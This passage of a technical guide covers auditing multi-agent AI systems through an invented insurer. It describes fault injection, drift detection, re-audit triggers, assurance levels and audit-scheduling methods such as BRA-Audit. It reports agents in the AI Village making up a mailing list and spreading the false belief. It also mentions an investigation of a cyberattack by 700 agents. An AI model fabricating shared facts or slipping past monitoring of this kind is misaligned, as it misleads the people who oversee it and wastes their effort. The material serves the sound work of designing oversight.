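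Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment for *When Messages Go Wrong*. On 100 tasks, they made messages between agents late, incomplete, outdated, wrong or missing. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so the better figures cover only tasks that succeeded without the fault. In two workflows where the worker's evidence had one route to the final decision, the faults made 96.5% to 97.2% of these tasks fail. In a third workflow, which gave the evidence a second route, they made 36.8% to 61.6% fail, depending on the model.

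These rates partly reflect strict scoring. One run counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because the message supporting that answer had lost three required fields. An auditor concerned only with wrong payments would count fewer failures.

Alarms are a poor substitute for checking results. Among the failures with full detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. For incomplete messages, the figure was 76.2%, because the receiving agent could still read them and carried on.

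The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) added false facts to questions in six workflows run on three models. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average when one agent received the false fact, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared. An auditor at the invented insurer should therefore plant errors in the claims store as well as in single agents' answers.

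None of these rates transfers directly to another deployment, because the experiments used different faults and different definitions of failure. An insurer that wants to know the rate for a particular deployment has to test that deployment.

### Replay, removal and replacement

Recorded tasks are a good source of test cases. In a replay, the auditor restores a task to a chosen point, changes one thing and lets the agents continue. Since agents can behave differently each time, the auditor also needs replays with no change for comparison. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the agent's original action as a placebo and continues both the changed and unchanged versions several times.

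*MASIF* (2026) describes replays of 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven multi-agent configurations, with either a corrected step or, as a placebo, no change. Correcting the step rescued substantially more failed runs than the placebo did in only four of the seven configurations. Without the placebo, an auditor could have credited the correction with recoveries that happened by chance.

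The auditor also has to restore everything that affects the outcome. For an insurance claim, that includes the claims store, the Thresholds note and each agent's context. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether a restored run is fit for comparison as a question to settle before comparing anything, because randomness and hidden state can make the run unfit.

Removing an agent tests something different from changing its output. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that removal lowered success in 91% of the cases tested. Replacing the agent's underlying model typically had about half the effect, and it raised success in 46% of cases. Which agents mattered most also depended on the method. Auditors can use removal to find the agents that the system can't run without, and replacement to find where the quality of the model makes a difference.

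For a boundary check, keeping an agent and changing what it passes on is usually better than removing it. If the invented insurer removed Fraud, Assessor's 600 weekly calls to it would go unanswered. The auditor would learn that Assessor needs an answer, but not whether the content of the answer affects the payment. Removal is also possible only if the remaining system still runs, as *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out.

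The agent whose output changed most is not always the source of an error. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it by picking the one with the largest change, they succeeded 43% of the time. Subtracting the part of each change that came from earlier agents raised the success rate to 77%.

### An invented test

Suppose the invented insurer worries about paying the wrong amount, and the auditor proposes auditing the call group of Triage, Assessor and Fraud as one unit. The auditor takes 400 recorded claims that went through Fraud and whose correct payments are known, and splits them at random into two halves. All eight agents process the claims in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where Payments sends its instructions to a dummy bank. Each claim starts with fresh copies of the claims store and the note.

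In one half, the auditor uses test software to change Fraud's answer so that it confirms an invoice total in which one item appears twice. In the other half, the answer passes through the same software unchanged. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of control to rule out the test software as the cause of any difference. They also checked whether each fault had reached its target, and 318 of their 16,200 planned faults had not.

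With the error, 30 of 200 payments are wrong. Without it, 6 of 200 are wrong. The difference is 15% − 3% = 12 percentage points, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.055,$$

so the interval runs from about 6.5 to 17.5 points. Payments therefore belongs inside the unit for this harm, although it lies outside the call group.

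The other 170 payments in the first half are correct, but later agents didn't necessarily correct 170 errors. Assessor may have noticed the duplicate item, or it may never have used Fraud's total. The auditor has to read the traces to find out which happened, and should be careful about leaving that to a language model. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic judge that marked agents as wrong when they were only reporting errors. If Assessor wrote that Fraud's total was wrong and repeated the number, such a judge could count the error as having spread.

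A small difference would have been harder to interpret. With 8 wrong payments against 6, the difference would be 1 percentage point and the interval about −2.6 to 4.6. That result is compatible with no effect or with one extra wrong payment in every 22 claims. The auditor should decide before the test what size of effect would be too large to ignore.

### Runs that share memory

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they aren't if they share memory. Suppose the auditor resets the claims store and the note only after every ten claims. A mistake in the first claim could get into the note and affect the next nine, so ten wrong payments might result from a single chance error.

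If $m$ outcomes in a batch have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. A test with $n$ runs in such batches therefore contains as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent runs. With $m = 10$ and $r = 0.2$, each half's 200 runs count as 200/2.8, or about 71. The interval becomes wider by a factor of $\sqrt{2.8}$ and runs from about 2.8 to 21.2 points. The insurer can still conclude that the error reaches Payments, but the effect might be under 3 points. With $r = 0.5$, the interval would include zero.

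Each half has only 20 batches, so any estimate of $r$ will be rough. An alternative is to resample whole batches many times and measure how much the difference varies. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole tasks in this way, since repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other.

Neither method helps if claims with and without the planted error share a batch. The error could then spread through the note to the claims that should be free of it, which would make the measured effect too small. The auditor should assign whole batches to one half or the other, or reset the memory after every claim.

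### When a result is final

A run can end before its outcome is settled. Payments may have sent an instruction that the bank hasn't processed, or a correction may be waiting in a queue. Casheekar and Tangirala call an outcome final when nothing still in progress can change the result the evaluator claims. In their replay of fixed tool calls, they recorded all 150 deliberately delayed writes as failures when they scored them at the end of the run, but all 150 succeeded when they waited.

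Their rule is to give a final label only after each effect that could change it has been blocked, followed to its end, or shown not to alter the conclusion. Suppose five payments in the insurer's error half are still pending and the other half has none. The number of wrong payments is then 30 to 35, and the two halves differ by 12 to 14.5 points. Either way, Payments belongs in the unit, so the auditor can report that conclusion and list the five payments as unresolved.

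Waiting for the payment to complete settles the result of one test but doesn't separate it from the next, because the payment's record may stay in the claims store for the next run to read. If the auditor clears the store too early, a delayed write can arrive afterwards. The auditor therefore has to wait for pending work to finish, restore the store, and check it before starting the next run. If two tests still share a relevant route after that, they don't count as separate.

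Casheekar and Tangirala cite a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent left behind instructions and files that later test runs found and used. They also reviewed the public documents of ten agent evaluations. In eight, the evaluators clearly stated what they reset or deliberately kept, but in only three did they give clear evidence for counting runs separately. In six, they didn't report what happened to unfinished work. One person coded the documents, and the evaluators may have had safeguards they didn't publish.

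### From simulation to pilot

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. For the invented insurer, the stages could be:

| Stage | What runs | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents in the unit, with scripts in place of the others | Whether an error spreads within the unit |
| Sandbox | All eight agents, with copied stores and a dummy bank | Whether an error crosses the boundary |
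| Pilot | All eight agents on a small share of live claims, with a person approving each payment | Whether the sandbox results hold for new claims |

A simulation that replaces Payments with a script can find obvious faults with little effort, but it can't show whether the real Payments agent would catch a wrong amount. The boundary check needs the real neighbouring agents, so it has to wait for the sandbox.

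In the pilot, a planted error could reach a real customer, so the auditor should either plant only errors that the person approving payments knows about and can reverse, or study errors that occur naturally. The pilot also has to last long enough for Thresholds to read the new decisions and write its next note, a step that a test of single claims would miss.

### Errors and routes outside the test

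Planted errors may not spread the way real ones do, since even the form of a number affects whether a model detects that it is wrong. When Singh and Pawar gave language models the altered figures, the models detected 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts.

The type of fault can even reverse the result. In Zhou and colleagues' workflow with two routes, wrong content in a message made 99.6% of online shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete messages made 53.0% of the shopping runs fail and 100% of the repair runs. An auditor who tested only one type of fault would have reached the wrong conclusion about which task was fragile. If the insurer has kept a record of Fraud's past mistakes, the best available remedy is to reuse those mistakes in the test.

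A test also covers only the interactions it provokes. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for testing multi-agent systems, notes that no existing work formally describes everything such a system can do. Testers therefore have no total against which to measure coverage. Injecting faults in more places widens coverage. For example, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark with faults in tools, models, safety filters, agents and the messages between them.

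The auditor can at least record which arrows on the influence graph carried anything during the test. If Payments never refused a payment in the 400 claims, the test provides no evidence about what Assessor does after a refusal, and the audit report should list that route as untested.

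## Detecting and judging changes in interaction

A boundary check shows which agents depended on one another when the test ran. A month later, the hypothetical insurer may have installed a new version of Assessor, or an engineer may have let Messages call an agent it had never called before. The auditor then has to notice the change and decide which of the audit's conclusions still hold.

### Four kinds of change

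Agents can appear or disappear. A team may add an agent to handle appeals, start a second copy of Assessor, or forget to switch off a test copy. The auditor can find these changes in the records of the system that starts and stops the agents.

Links between agents can appear or disappear even if the agents don't change. A lost link is easy to overlook because the system may run more smoothly without it. If Assessor stopped calling Fraud, claims would go through faster and no agent would report an error.

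Traffic can shift between existing links. To detect this, the auditor should track returns per claim, because the raw count also changes with the number of claims. Suppose the invented insurer's Assessor normally returns 100 of 1,000 weekly claims to Triage, and one week it returns 130. If each return were an independent event, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so 130 would be three standard deviations above normal. But a storm that raised the week's claims to 1,300 would also produce 130 returns, without any agent behaving differently. The auditor should use several past weeks to see how much the rate usually varies.

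Finally, the meaning of messages can change while the agents, links and traffic stay the same. Suppose Assessor marks some claims "urgent" when it sends them to Fraud. At first "urgent" may mean that the customer has nowhere to live, and later that the claim is close to a deadline, a change that counting calls would not detect.

Some systems add and drop links for every task. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists six recent designs that choose a communication pattern for each query. New links are normal in such a system, so the auditor needs a different baseline, such as a list of the links that the agents are allowed to create.

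### How an invented list became a fact

Reid and colleagues call a change of meaning "shared-understanding drift" when the agents' common vocabulary, conventions and files no longer match the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. In their main example, a group of agents came to believe that a made-up list of 93 contacts was real because of an empty file. This happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a persistent memory, and share a group chat. Four of the agents, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event.

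o3 made up the list, and Sonnet created the file, which it named `RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93`. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The search lasted four days and used more than eight hours of each agent's time before a person ended it. The agents already shared the file system, so a comparison of link maps from before and after would have shown nothing unusual.

Measuring how much the agents' statements change could even have been misleading. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines the drift of agent $i$ in round $t$ as

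$$D_i^{(t)} = d\bigl(y_i^{(t)},\, y_i^{(t-1)}\bigr),$$

the distance in meaning between its latest output and the one before. Low drift indicates stability, but the paper notes that agents can also settle on a false belief. Agents that kept repeating that the list existed would have scored well.

A better test compares the agents with something outside the group. Reid and colleagues recommend periodically checking facts and key terms against an external source, and recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. Such a record would have shown that Sonnet had made the empty file itself. They suggested these remedies in hindsight, and nobody has rerun the case with them in place. Mixing models from different companies looks like a weaker remedy, because the Village already did this and the false belief spread anyway.

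At the invented insurer, the auditor could keep 50 old claims with agreed answers and give them to the agents every month. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) offers statistical tests for comparing responses like these over time. The method represents each agent as a point in a common space at each date, so an analyst can test whether one agent or a whole group has moved. It needs no access to the agents' internals, which helps when a supplier keeps them private. It can only show that behaviour has changed, so someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful.

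If the monthly test runs agents one at a time, it could also miss drift that arises between them. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) proposes checking whether the output of one turn reaches the next prompt unchanged, apart from any declared transformation. If Assessor's answer contained four conditions and only three reached Payments, this check would find the loss even if both agents worked as designed.

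It is hard to say how often to run such checks. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and that the decline later sped up. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows and depend on how its designers modelled drift. The invented insurer's Assessor receives about 180 new claims a working day from Triage, so if each claim counted as one interaction, it would pass 73 on its first morning. An insurer should measure its own agents before adopting a schedule based on the simulation's figures.

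### Choosing a time window

A graph of interactions combines the calls from some period, and the length of that period affects what the auditor sees.

A graph that covers a short window can miss loops. The invented insurer's Assessor returns 100 claims to Triage in a 40-hour week, or 2.5 an hour. If the returns come at random, the chance of an hour without any is $e^{-2.5}$, so Triage would seem to have left the call group in about 8% of hourly graphs, although nothing had changed. The loop through Thresholds is slower. If Thresholds writes its note once a week, no daily graph can contain the whole route from Assessor's decisions to the note and back.

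A long window hides when things happened. A link that worked for one day looks permanent in a graph of the whole year. The graph can also contain loops that never operated. If Reader could call Messages only in June, and Messages could call Reader only in January, the yearly graph would show the two agents calling each other, even though nothing could have gone from Reader to Messages and back.

It therefore makes sense to draw the graph separately for a day, a week and a quarter. A link is new if it appears in this week's graph but not in the previous quarter's, and rare if it appears in the quarter's graph but in few of the weekly ones.

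### Why the order of calls matters

Suppose agent Y calls agent Z on Monday, and agent X calls Y on Tuesday. Nothing from X could have reached Z, because Y had finished its call to Z before X's call arrived. A graph of the week's calls still shows a path from X to Y to Z. It would look the same if the calls had come in the opposite order, in which case something from X could have reached Z. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) gives a similar example, in which two sequences of links produce the same combined graph but only one allows anything to travel the whole path.

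In network research, a time-respecting path is a route that follows links in the order they occurred. Researchers often add a limit, $\delta$, on the time between one link and the next. For agents, a sensible limit depends on memory. If Y's memory is cleared when a task ends, Y can pass on information from X only during that task. If Y keeps notes, a message from X on Tuesday could affect Y's call to Z a month later.

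The answers to calls also carry information. When Y answers X on Tuesday, the answer may include something Y learned from Z on Monday. Z could therefore have influenced X, even though the only path between them in the call graph runs from X to Z. To work out where an error could have spread, an auditor needs the times of both the calls and the answers.

*Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks* (2012) measures how misleading a combined graph is with a ratio called causal fidelity:

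$$c = \frac{\text{paths that follow the order of events}}{\text{all paths in the combined graph}}.$$

A value of 1 means that every path in the combined graph was possible, and a value near 0 means that hardly any were.

Studies of other networks give quite different answers. *Disease spread through animal movements* (2016) found that, in the German pig trade, a disease could spread from an average starting point to 23,154 other places in the combined graph, compared with 17,187 when the analysis respected the order of shipments. The combined graph overstated the average reach by 35%. *Causal Paths in Temporal Networks of Face-to-Face Human Interactions* (2020) found the combined graph to be a good approximation in all the social settings it examined, at least for processes with a timescale close to the usual gap between contacts.

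Neither result transfers to AI agents. The invented insurer's traces already record the order of calls within each claim, so the auditor needs a combined graph mainly to study how one claim affects another. Even an accurate graph goes out of date. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) points out that a path present in one period may not exist in any later one.

### A new call in week six

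In week six, the invented insurer's Messages agent starts calling Assessor 50 times a week. Suppose that customers have begun to reply to their letters, and that Messages asks Assessor to look again at the claims they dispute. Without Thresholds, which makes no calls, the call graph is now:

```
Intake --------> Triage <---> Assessor <---> Fraud
  |                            |     ^
  v                            v     |
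Reader                  Payments --> Messages
```

The new link adds 50 calls a week, raising the total from 5,200 to 5,250, and accounts for 0.95% of all calls. But a claim can now go from Assessor to Payments, then to Messages and back to Assessor, so the call group grows from three agents to five. An auditor who ignores links that account for less than 1% of calls would see no change.

If the insurer logs every call, the easiest way to find the new link is to compare this week's list of caller-receiver pairs with the baseline list. This needs no cutoff and works after a single call. Eight agents can form 56 such pairs, and the insurer normally uses only eight of them, so someone can look into every new one. With 800 agents, which could form 639,200 pairs, the auditor would probably have to rank the new ones.

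If the logs have gaps, or the auditor wants to know what the calls contain, the alternative is to read complete traces of randomly chosen claims. If each of the 50 calls concerns a different claim, 5% of the week's 1,000 claims contain one. The chance that $n$ traces include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which reaches 95% at $n = 59$. Those 59 traces hold about 310 calls, and a random sample of 310 separate calls would have almost the same chance of including the new link. The advantage of complete traces is that they also show what the customer wrote, what Assessor decided and whether another payment followed.

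The figure of 59 depends on how the calls are spread across claims. If Messages made all 50 calls about ten difficult claims, only 1% of traces would contain one, and the auditor would need to read 299. A sample limited to closed claims could miss disputes that are still open. Reading fewer traces each week delays discovery. An auditor who reads 20 a week has a 64% chance of seeing the new call in the first week and needs three weeks to reach 95%, by which time Messages has made 150 calls.

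### Size and consequence

The number of calls says little about how much a change matters. Here are three possible changes at the invented insurer:

| Change | Extra calls per week | New route to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Intake sends every claim form to Reader twice | 1,000 (19%) | None |
| Messages asks Assessor to review disputed claims | 50 (about 1%) | From Messages, through Assessor |
| Triage sends three small claims straight to Payments | 3 (0.06%) | From Triage, without Assessor |

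Ranking these changes by volume would put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about improper payments. Volume would still be useful for other purposes, since the doubled calls to Reader might reveal a software fault or explain a higher computing bill.

To measure changes by their consequences, the auditor starts from an action that could do harm, such as a payment, and lists every agent that can reach Payments through a chain of calls. Before week six the list is Intake, Triage, Assessor and Fraud, and the new call adds Messages. The auditor can also delete Assessor from the graph and check whether any agent can still reach Payments. In week six none can, so every route to a payment still goes through Assessor. If Triage called Payments directly, Intake and Triage could both still reach it after the deletion, which would show that some payments could avoid Assessor's review.

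In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give several reasons not to judge a change by its size. Switching on a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model can greatly alter the risk, even if the underlying model stays the same. They call the resulting gap between the audited system and the running one "configuration drift".

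Measures based on routes also miss some changes, including changes of meaning like the one in the AI Village. At the invented insurer, they stop being informative once the auditor includes influence through the claims store, because every agent can already reach Payments that way. The auditor then has to compare what each route can carry, such as a request, a payment amount or a general rule in the Thresholds note.

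### Baselines, re-audit triggers and expiry dates

An auditor can turn these measures into a procedure with four parts.

1. Record a baseline. For each agent, this covers the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. For the deployment, it covers the list of links, several weeks of traffic per claim, and the agents' answers to the monthly test claims.
2. Name the re-audit triggers. These should include any new agent or link, any new route to a sensitive action, a new model version, a traffic rate outside its normal range, and a changed answer to a test claim.
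3. Set an expiry date, to deal with changes that no trigger catches.
4. State which conclusions lapse after which change, so that one new link doesn't force the auditor to start again from the beginning.

When agents choose their own links, the baseline can be a set of limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification that lists an application's agents, tools, data sources and points where a person must step in, along with rules on how the graph of links may change while the application runs. One component enforces these rules, and another checks the interactions themselves and records events for later audit. An auditor could treat every attempt to exceed the limits as a trigger for review. Changes within the limits can still do harm if the limits are too wide, so the specification also needs to be audited.

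The fourth part is easiest to see in an example. The table applies it to the invented insurer.

| Audit conclusion | What makes it lapse | Status after the week-six call |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved every payment above $10,000 in March | Evidence that the March records are incomplete or altered | Stands |
| Reader extracts the correct amounts | A new model, tool or instruction for Reader, or a new type of claim form | Stands |
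| Payments pays what Assessor approved | A change to either agent or to the form of the approval | Suspended until the auditor checks some disputed claims |
| Claims don't circulate among Triage, Assessor and Fraud for more than two days | A change to any of the three, or a new call into the group | Lapses |
| Nothing a customer writes after a payment can start another one | Any new route from Messages to Payments | Lapses |

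The conclusion about Triage, Assessor and Fraud has lapsed because the auditor tested them only on recorded claims from Intake. Since week six, some of their work has come from Messages, and the amount depends on their own earlier decisions. The old test therefore no longer represents their workload.

Brundage and colleagues propose much the same rule for certificates. Each should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and say what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation must apply for an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. They admit there is no consensus yet on which changes in an AI system should require a new certificate, and warn auditors against overreacting.

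Overreacting to false alarms is a practical risk. If an insurer has ten independent triggers, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm in any week, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% a week, and the insurer should expect about ten a year. Suspending a conclusion helps because reading some of the 50 new calls takes much less work than a new audit, and the conclusion is reinstated if the alarm is false.

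To choose an expiry date, the auditor needs a rough idea of how often important changes go unnoticed. If they occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per week, the chance that none has occurred after $t$ weeks is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the invented insurer makes an important change about once every 20 weeks and its triggers catch four out of five. One then goes unnoticed every 100 weeks on average, so $\lambda = 0.01$. The chance that the conclusion is still free of unnoticed changes falls to 90% after

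$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.9}{0.01} \approx 10.5 \text{ weeks}.$$

If the triggers catch only half of the changes, the same calculation gives 4.2 weeks. Few organisations will know this proportion, but they can estimate it by deliberately making harmless changes, such as a test call from Reader to Messages, and counting how many set off a trigger.

### Periodic and continuous auditing

An auditor who examines the invented insurer once a quarter would first see the week-six link at the end of week 13, after 400 calls. A weekly comparison of caller-receiver pairs would find it after 50 calls, and a continuous one after the first. But an automatic comparison only finds changes it has been programmed to detect. Deciding whether "urgent" still means the same thing requires reading actual claims carefully, which nobody can do continuously.

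Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour, which can change at any time.

They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates, and the last column gives the forecasts they made in January 2026.

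| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | The system from outside, with a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, extensive documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any concern | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
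| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ in how well they deal with change. Conclusions at AAL-1 soon go out of date. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the system they examined is the one in use, and do limited continuous monitoring. At AAL-3, unlike the lower levels, a certificate automatically loses its status after a material change, but the auditor still assumes that the monitoring works as intended. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying to deceive the auditor.

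These levels were designed for auditing organisations that develop frontier models, including their unreleased systems, computing hardware and internal decisions. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only deploy other people's models, such as the invented insurer, so the costs they give are no guide to what an insurer would pay. They argue that an audit of a deploying company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system it builds on. An update from the model's supplier should therefore trigger a re-audit at the insurer, even if nobody there has changed anything.

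The principle of matching checks to the rate of change does carry over. The insurer can easily automate the weekly comparison because it owns all eight agents and their logs. The comparison would still be monitoring, so the auditor would confirm that it ran every week, that its alarms worked and that someone dealt with them.

### Agents that organise themselves

When agents decide among themselves who does what, an auditor may have no usual pattern to compare with. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a method called iCORE, which keeps track of the work instead of looking for a stable pattern of links. Its record has three parts:

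$$X = (G, Q, \Pi).$$

The cooperation graph, $G$, contains the agents' actions and outputs in order. If two agents interact twice, $G$ has a separate point for each interaction, so it keeps the order that a combined graph loses. The obligation graph, $Q$, lists each piece of work, its status and the agent responsible for it. The audit map, $\Pi$, connects each action to the work it affected, names the operation and stores the evidence for it.

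At the invented insurer, the call from Messages to Assessor would appear in $G$ as a new action. $Q$ would gain an obligation to review the disputed claim, and $\Pi$ would record why the claim had reopened. If the insurer had never declared reopening as a permitted operation, iCORE could not accept the obligation as valid work and could record it only as blocked, rejected or in need of repair. In that case, the auditor would learn of the change from the first such call.

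iCORE certifies two properties. Work soundness requires every current statement about the work that could affect the result to have a finite justification, based on recorded actions and valid evidence. Agent-assignment stability requires that no other available agent would do a piece of work better by more than a set margin, $\epsilon$, on a scale fixed in advance. An overall quality score averages the two:

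$$\text{quality} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{soundness} + \text{assignment stability}),$$

where each term is the weighted share of the work that meets the requirement.

A group of agents could reorganise itself every hour and still score 100% for "stability", because the score doesn't measure whether the interactions stay the same. That makes iCORE a poor detector of change in general, but a useful check on whether the work is still justified after a change. The check is only as good as the rules for accepting evidence. In the AI Village, the invented list would have passed a rule based on the file's name but failed one based on the number of contacts in it.

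A second component, iCORE-Audit, intervenes when evidence is missing, work stalls, a clearly better agent is available or the quality score falls too low. It has a designated agent propose a repair, then audits it. The audit compares the state before and after the repair on a set of tasks fixed in advance, to stop agents from raising the score by deleting difficult work.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six types of structured task, with three agents in each. The main experiments were 540 controlled runs and 108 runs with a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The table shows final performance, the weighted share of required work that the agents got right.

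| Method | Controlled runs | Real language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four simpler methods | 67.1% | 49.5% |
| iCORE, recording only | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| iCORE-Audit | 78.9% | 66.7% |

The paper's headline gains of 15.1 and 31.0 percentage points compare iCORE-Audit with recording alone, which did worse than the best simpler method. Compared with that method, the gains are 11.8 and 17.2 points, which is still substantial given that this demanding comparison uses the best of the four in each column. The results suggest that the benefit comes from acting on the record, since agents that only had access to it did no better.

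The quality score also rose, by 11.5 points in the controlled runs and 26.4 points with the language model. None of the 620 recorded interventions lowered quality on the tasks it affected, because iCORE-Audit rejects any repair that would.

It is unclear how well the method would work in an ordinary company. The language model was tiny by current standards, and it chose from a limited set of options instead of doing open-ended work. iCORE also assumes the agents cooperate and the application lists all of them before the run starts. An agent added in week six would need a new declaration before iCORE could cover it.

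### Tests on live systems

The clearest measurements of change among live agents come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that repeated measurements of sampled posts over two months detected changes in how concentrated the vocabulary was and how far the content moved between samples. It also cites MoltGraph, for which Mukherjee and colleagues followed the network's changing links for 30 days. Researchers can therefore track both links and meaning on a live network. But Moltbook is a public forum, and a change in what agents post there doesn't lead to any obvious equivalent of a wrong insurance payment.

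The other methods have had less realistic tests. *Agent Drift* relies on simulation, Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype, and Zhang and colleagues used structured tasks. The figures on time order come from data on pigs and people. Early pilots of AAL-1 audits examined real AI systems, but the organisations audited were developers of frontier models. None of this work measures how many harmful changes a set of re-audit triggers would catch in a company's deployment, so an organisation that relies on triggers has to test them by planting changes itself.

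## Deciding which interactions to inspect, and who inspects them

A re-audit trigger alerts the auditor to a change, but many faults occur while the agents, links and traffic look normal. Catching those faults requires inspecting the work itself. The invented insurer's agents make 5,200 calls a week, so the auditor has to choose which ones to inspect. The auditor also has to decide how far to trust the inspector, which may be another AI agent.

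### Four ways to inspect

The table compares four strategies at the invented insurer, supposing that a single call contains a fault.

| What the auditor inspects | Inspections per week | When the fault comes to light | How easy it is to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final results only | 1,000 | After the claim closes, perhaps after the money has gone | Hard, since any earlier agent may be the source |
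| Every call | 5,200 | Almost at once | Easy |
| A random 10% of calls | 520 | Almost at once or, nine times in ten, never | Easy if the sample includes the faulty call |
| One chosen audit point per claim | 1,000 | When the claim reaches that point | Moderate, since the fault lies somewhere before that point |

Auditors who inspect only final results make few inspections, but they have to trace each wrong result back to its cause. This is hard because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single log holds the agents' whole chain of reasoning.

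Reading everything can be very expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that using AI models to analyse the agents' transcripts and message board cost roughly $400,000 in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million. They also had doubts about whether the AI's reports were truthful. These figures are an extreme case, since an insurance claim produces far less text than a cyberattack by 700 agents.

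More inspections also mean more false alarms. In tests of the BRA-Audit method on runs with nothing wrong, inspecting every candidate output raised a false alarm in 12% of logic problems and 16% of research tasks. Inspecting 40% of the outputs reduced these rates to 4.7% and 6%. If the insurer had the same rates as the logic problems, 1,000 sound claims a week would produce 120 false alarms under full inspection and 47 under partial inspection. Jin, Sokol and Wagman argue in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (2026) that when people must review what an AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

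A 10% random sample will usually miss a fault that occurs only once, but if the same fault affects 20 calls a week, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The sample also gives a fair estimate of how often calls go wrong, which deliberately chosen audit points can't do. If 26 of the 520 sampled calls are wrong, the weekly error rate is about 5%, give or take 2 percentage points.

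### How BRA-Audit chooses audit points

In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues propose a way to allocate a limited number of inspections while the agents work in rounds. An auditor agent carries out the inspections.

1. After each round, the scheduler draws a graph of outputs. Each point is one output, such as a message or a tool's result, and an arrow runs from one output to another that depends on it. Two exchanges between the same agents produce separate points, so the graph has no loops.
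2. The scheduler gives each output $u$ a weight,

$$w(u) = g(u)\,\bigl(1 + d(u)\bigr),$$

where $g(u)$ is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it and $d(u)$ is the number of later outputs that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

3. For each output, the scheduler follows the arrows backward and stops each branch at the first audit point. It adds up the weights of the output itself and of everything unchecked that feeds into it. The sum of these totals over all outputs is the total unchecked exposure, $J$.
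4. The scheduler picks the output whose inspection would lower $J$ the most, recalculates, and picks again until the budget runs out. The budget is a fixed share of the candidate outputs.
5. In the next round, the auditor agent reads everything between each audit point and the ones before it. If the work is safe, later agents can rely on it for that round. If not, the system blocks it, undoes whatever it affected, and runs and audits that stretch again.

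Suppose a claim at the invented insurer produces four outputs in a row, and each agent has an audit gap of 1. The last four columns show each output's exposure with no audit, then with an audit of the first, second or third output.

| Output | Weight | No audit | Audit Triage | Audit Assessor | Audit Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage's route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Assessor's decision | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
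| Payments' instruction | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Messages' letter | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total, $J$ | | 30 | 18 | 16 | 21 |

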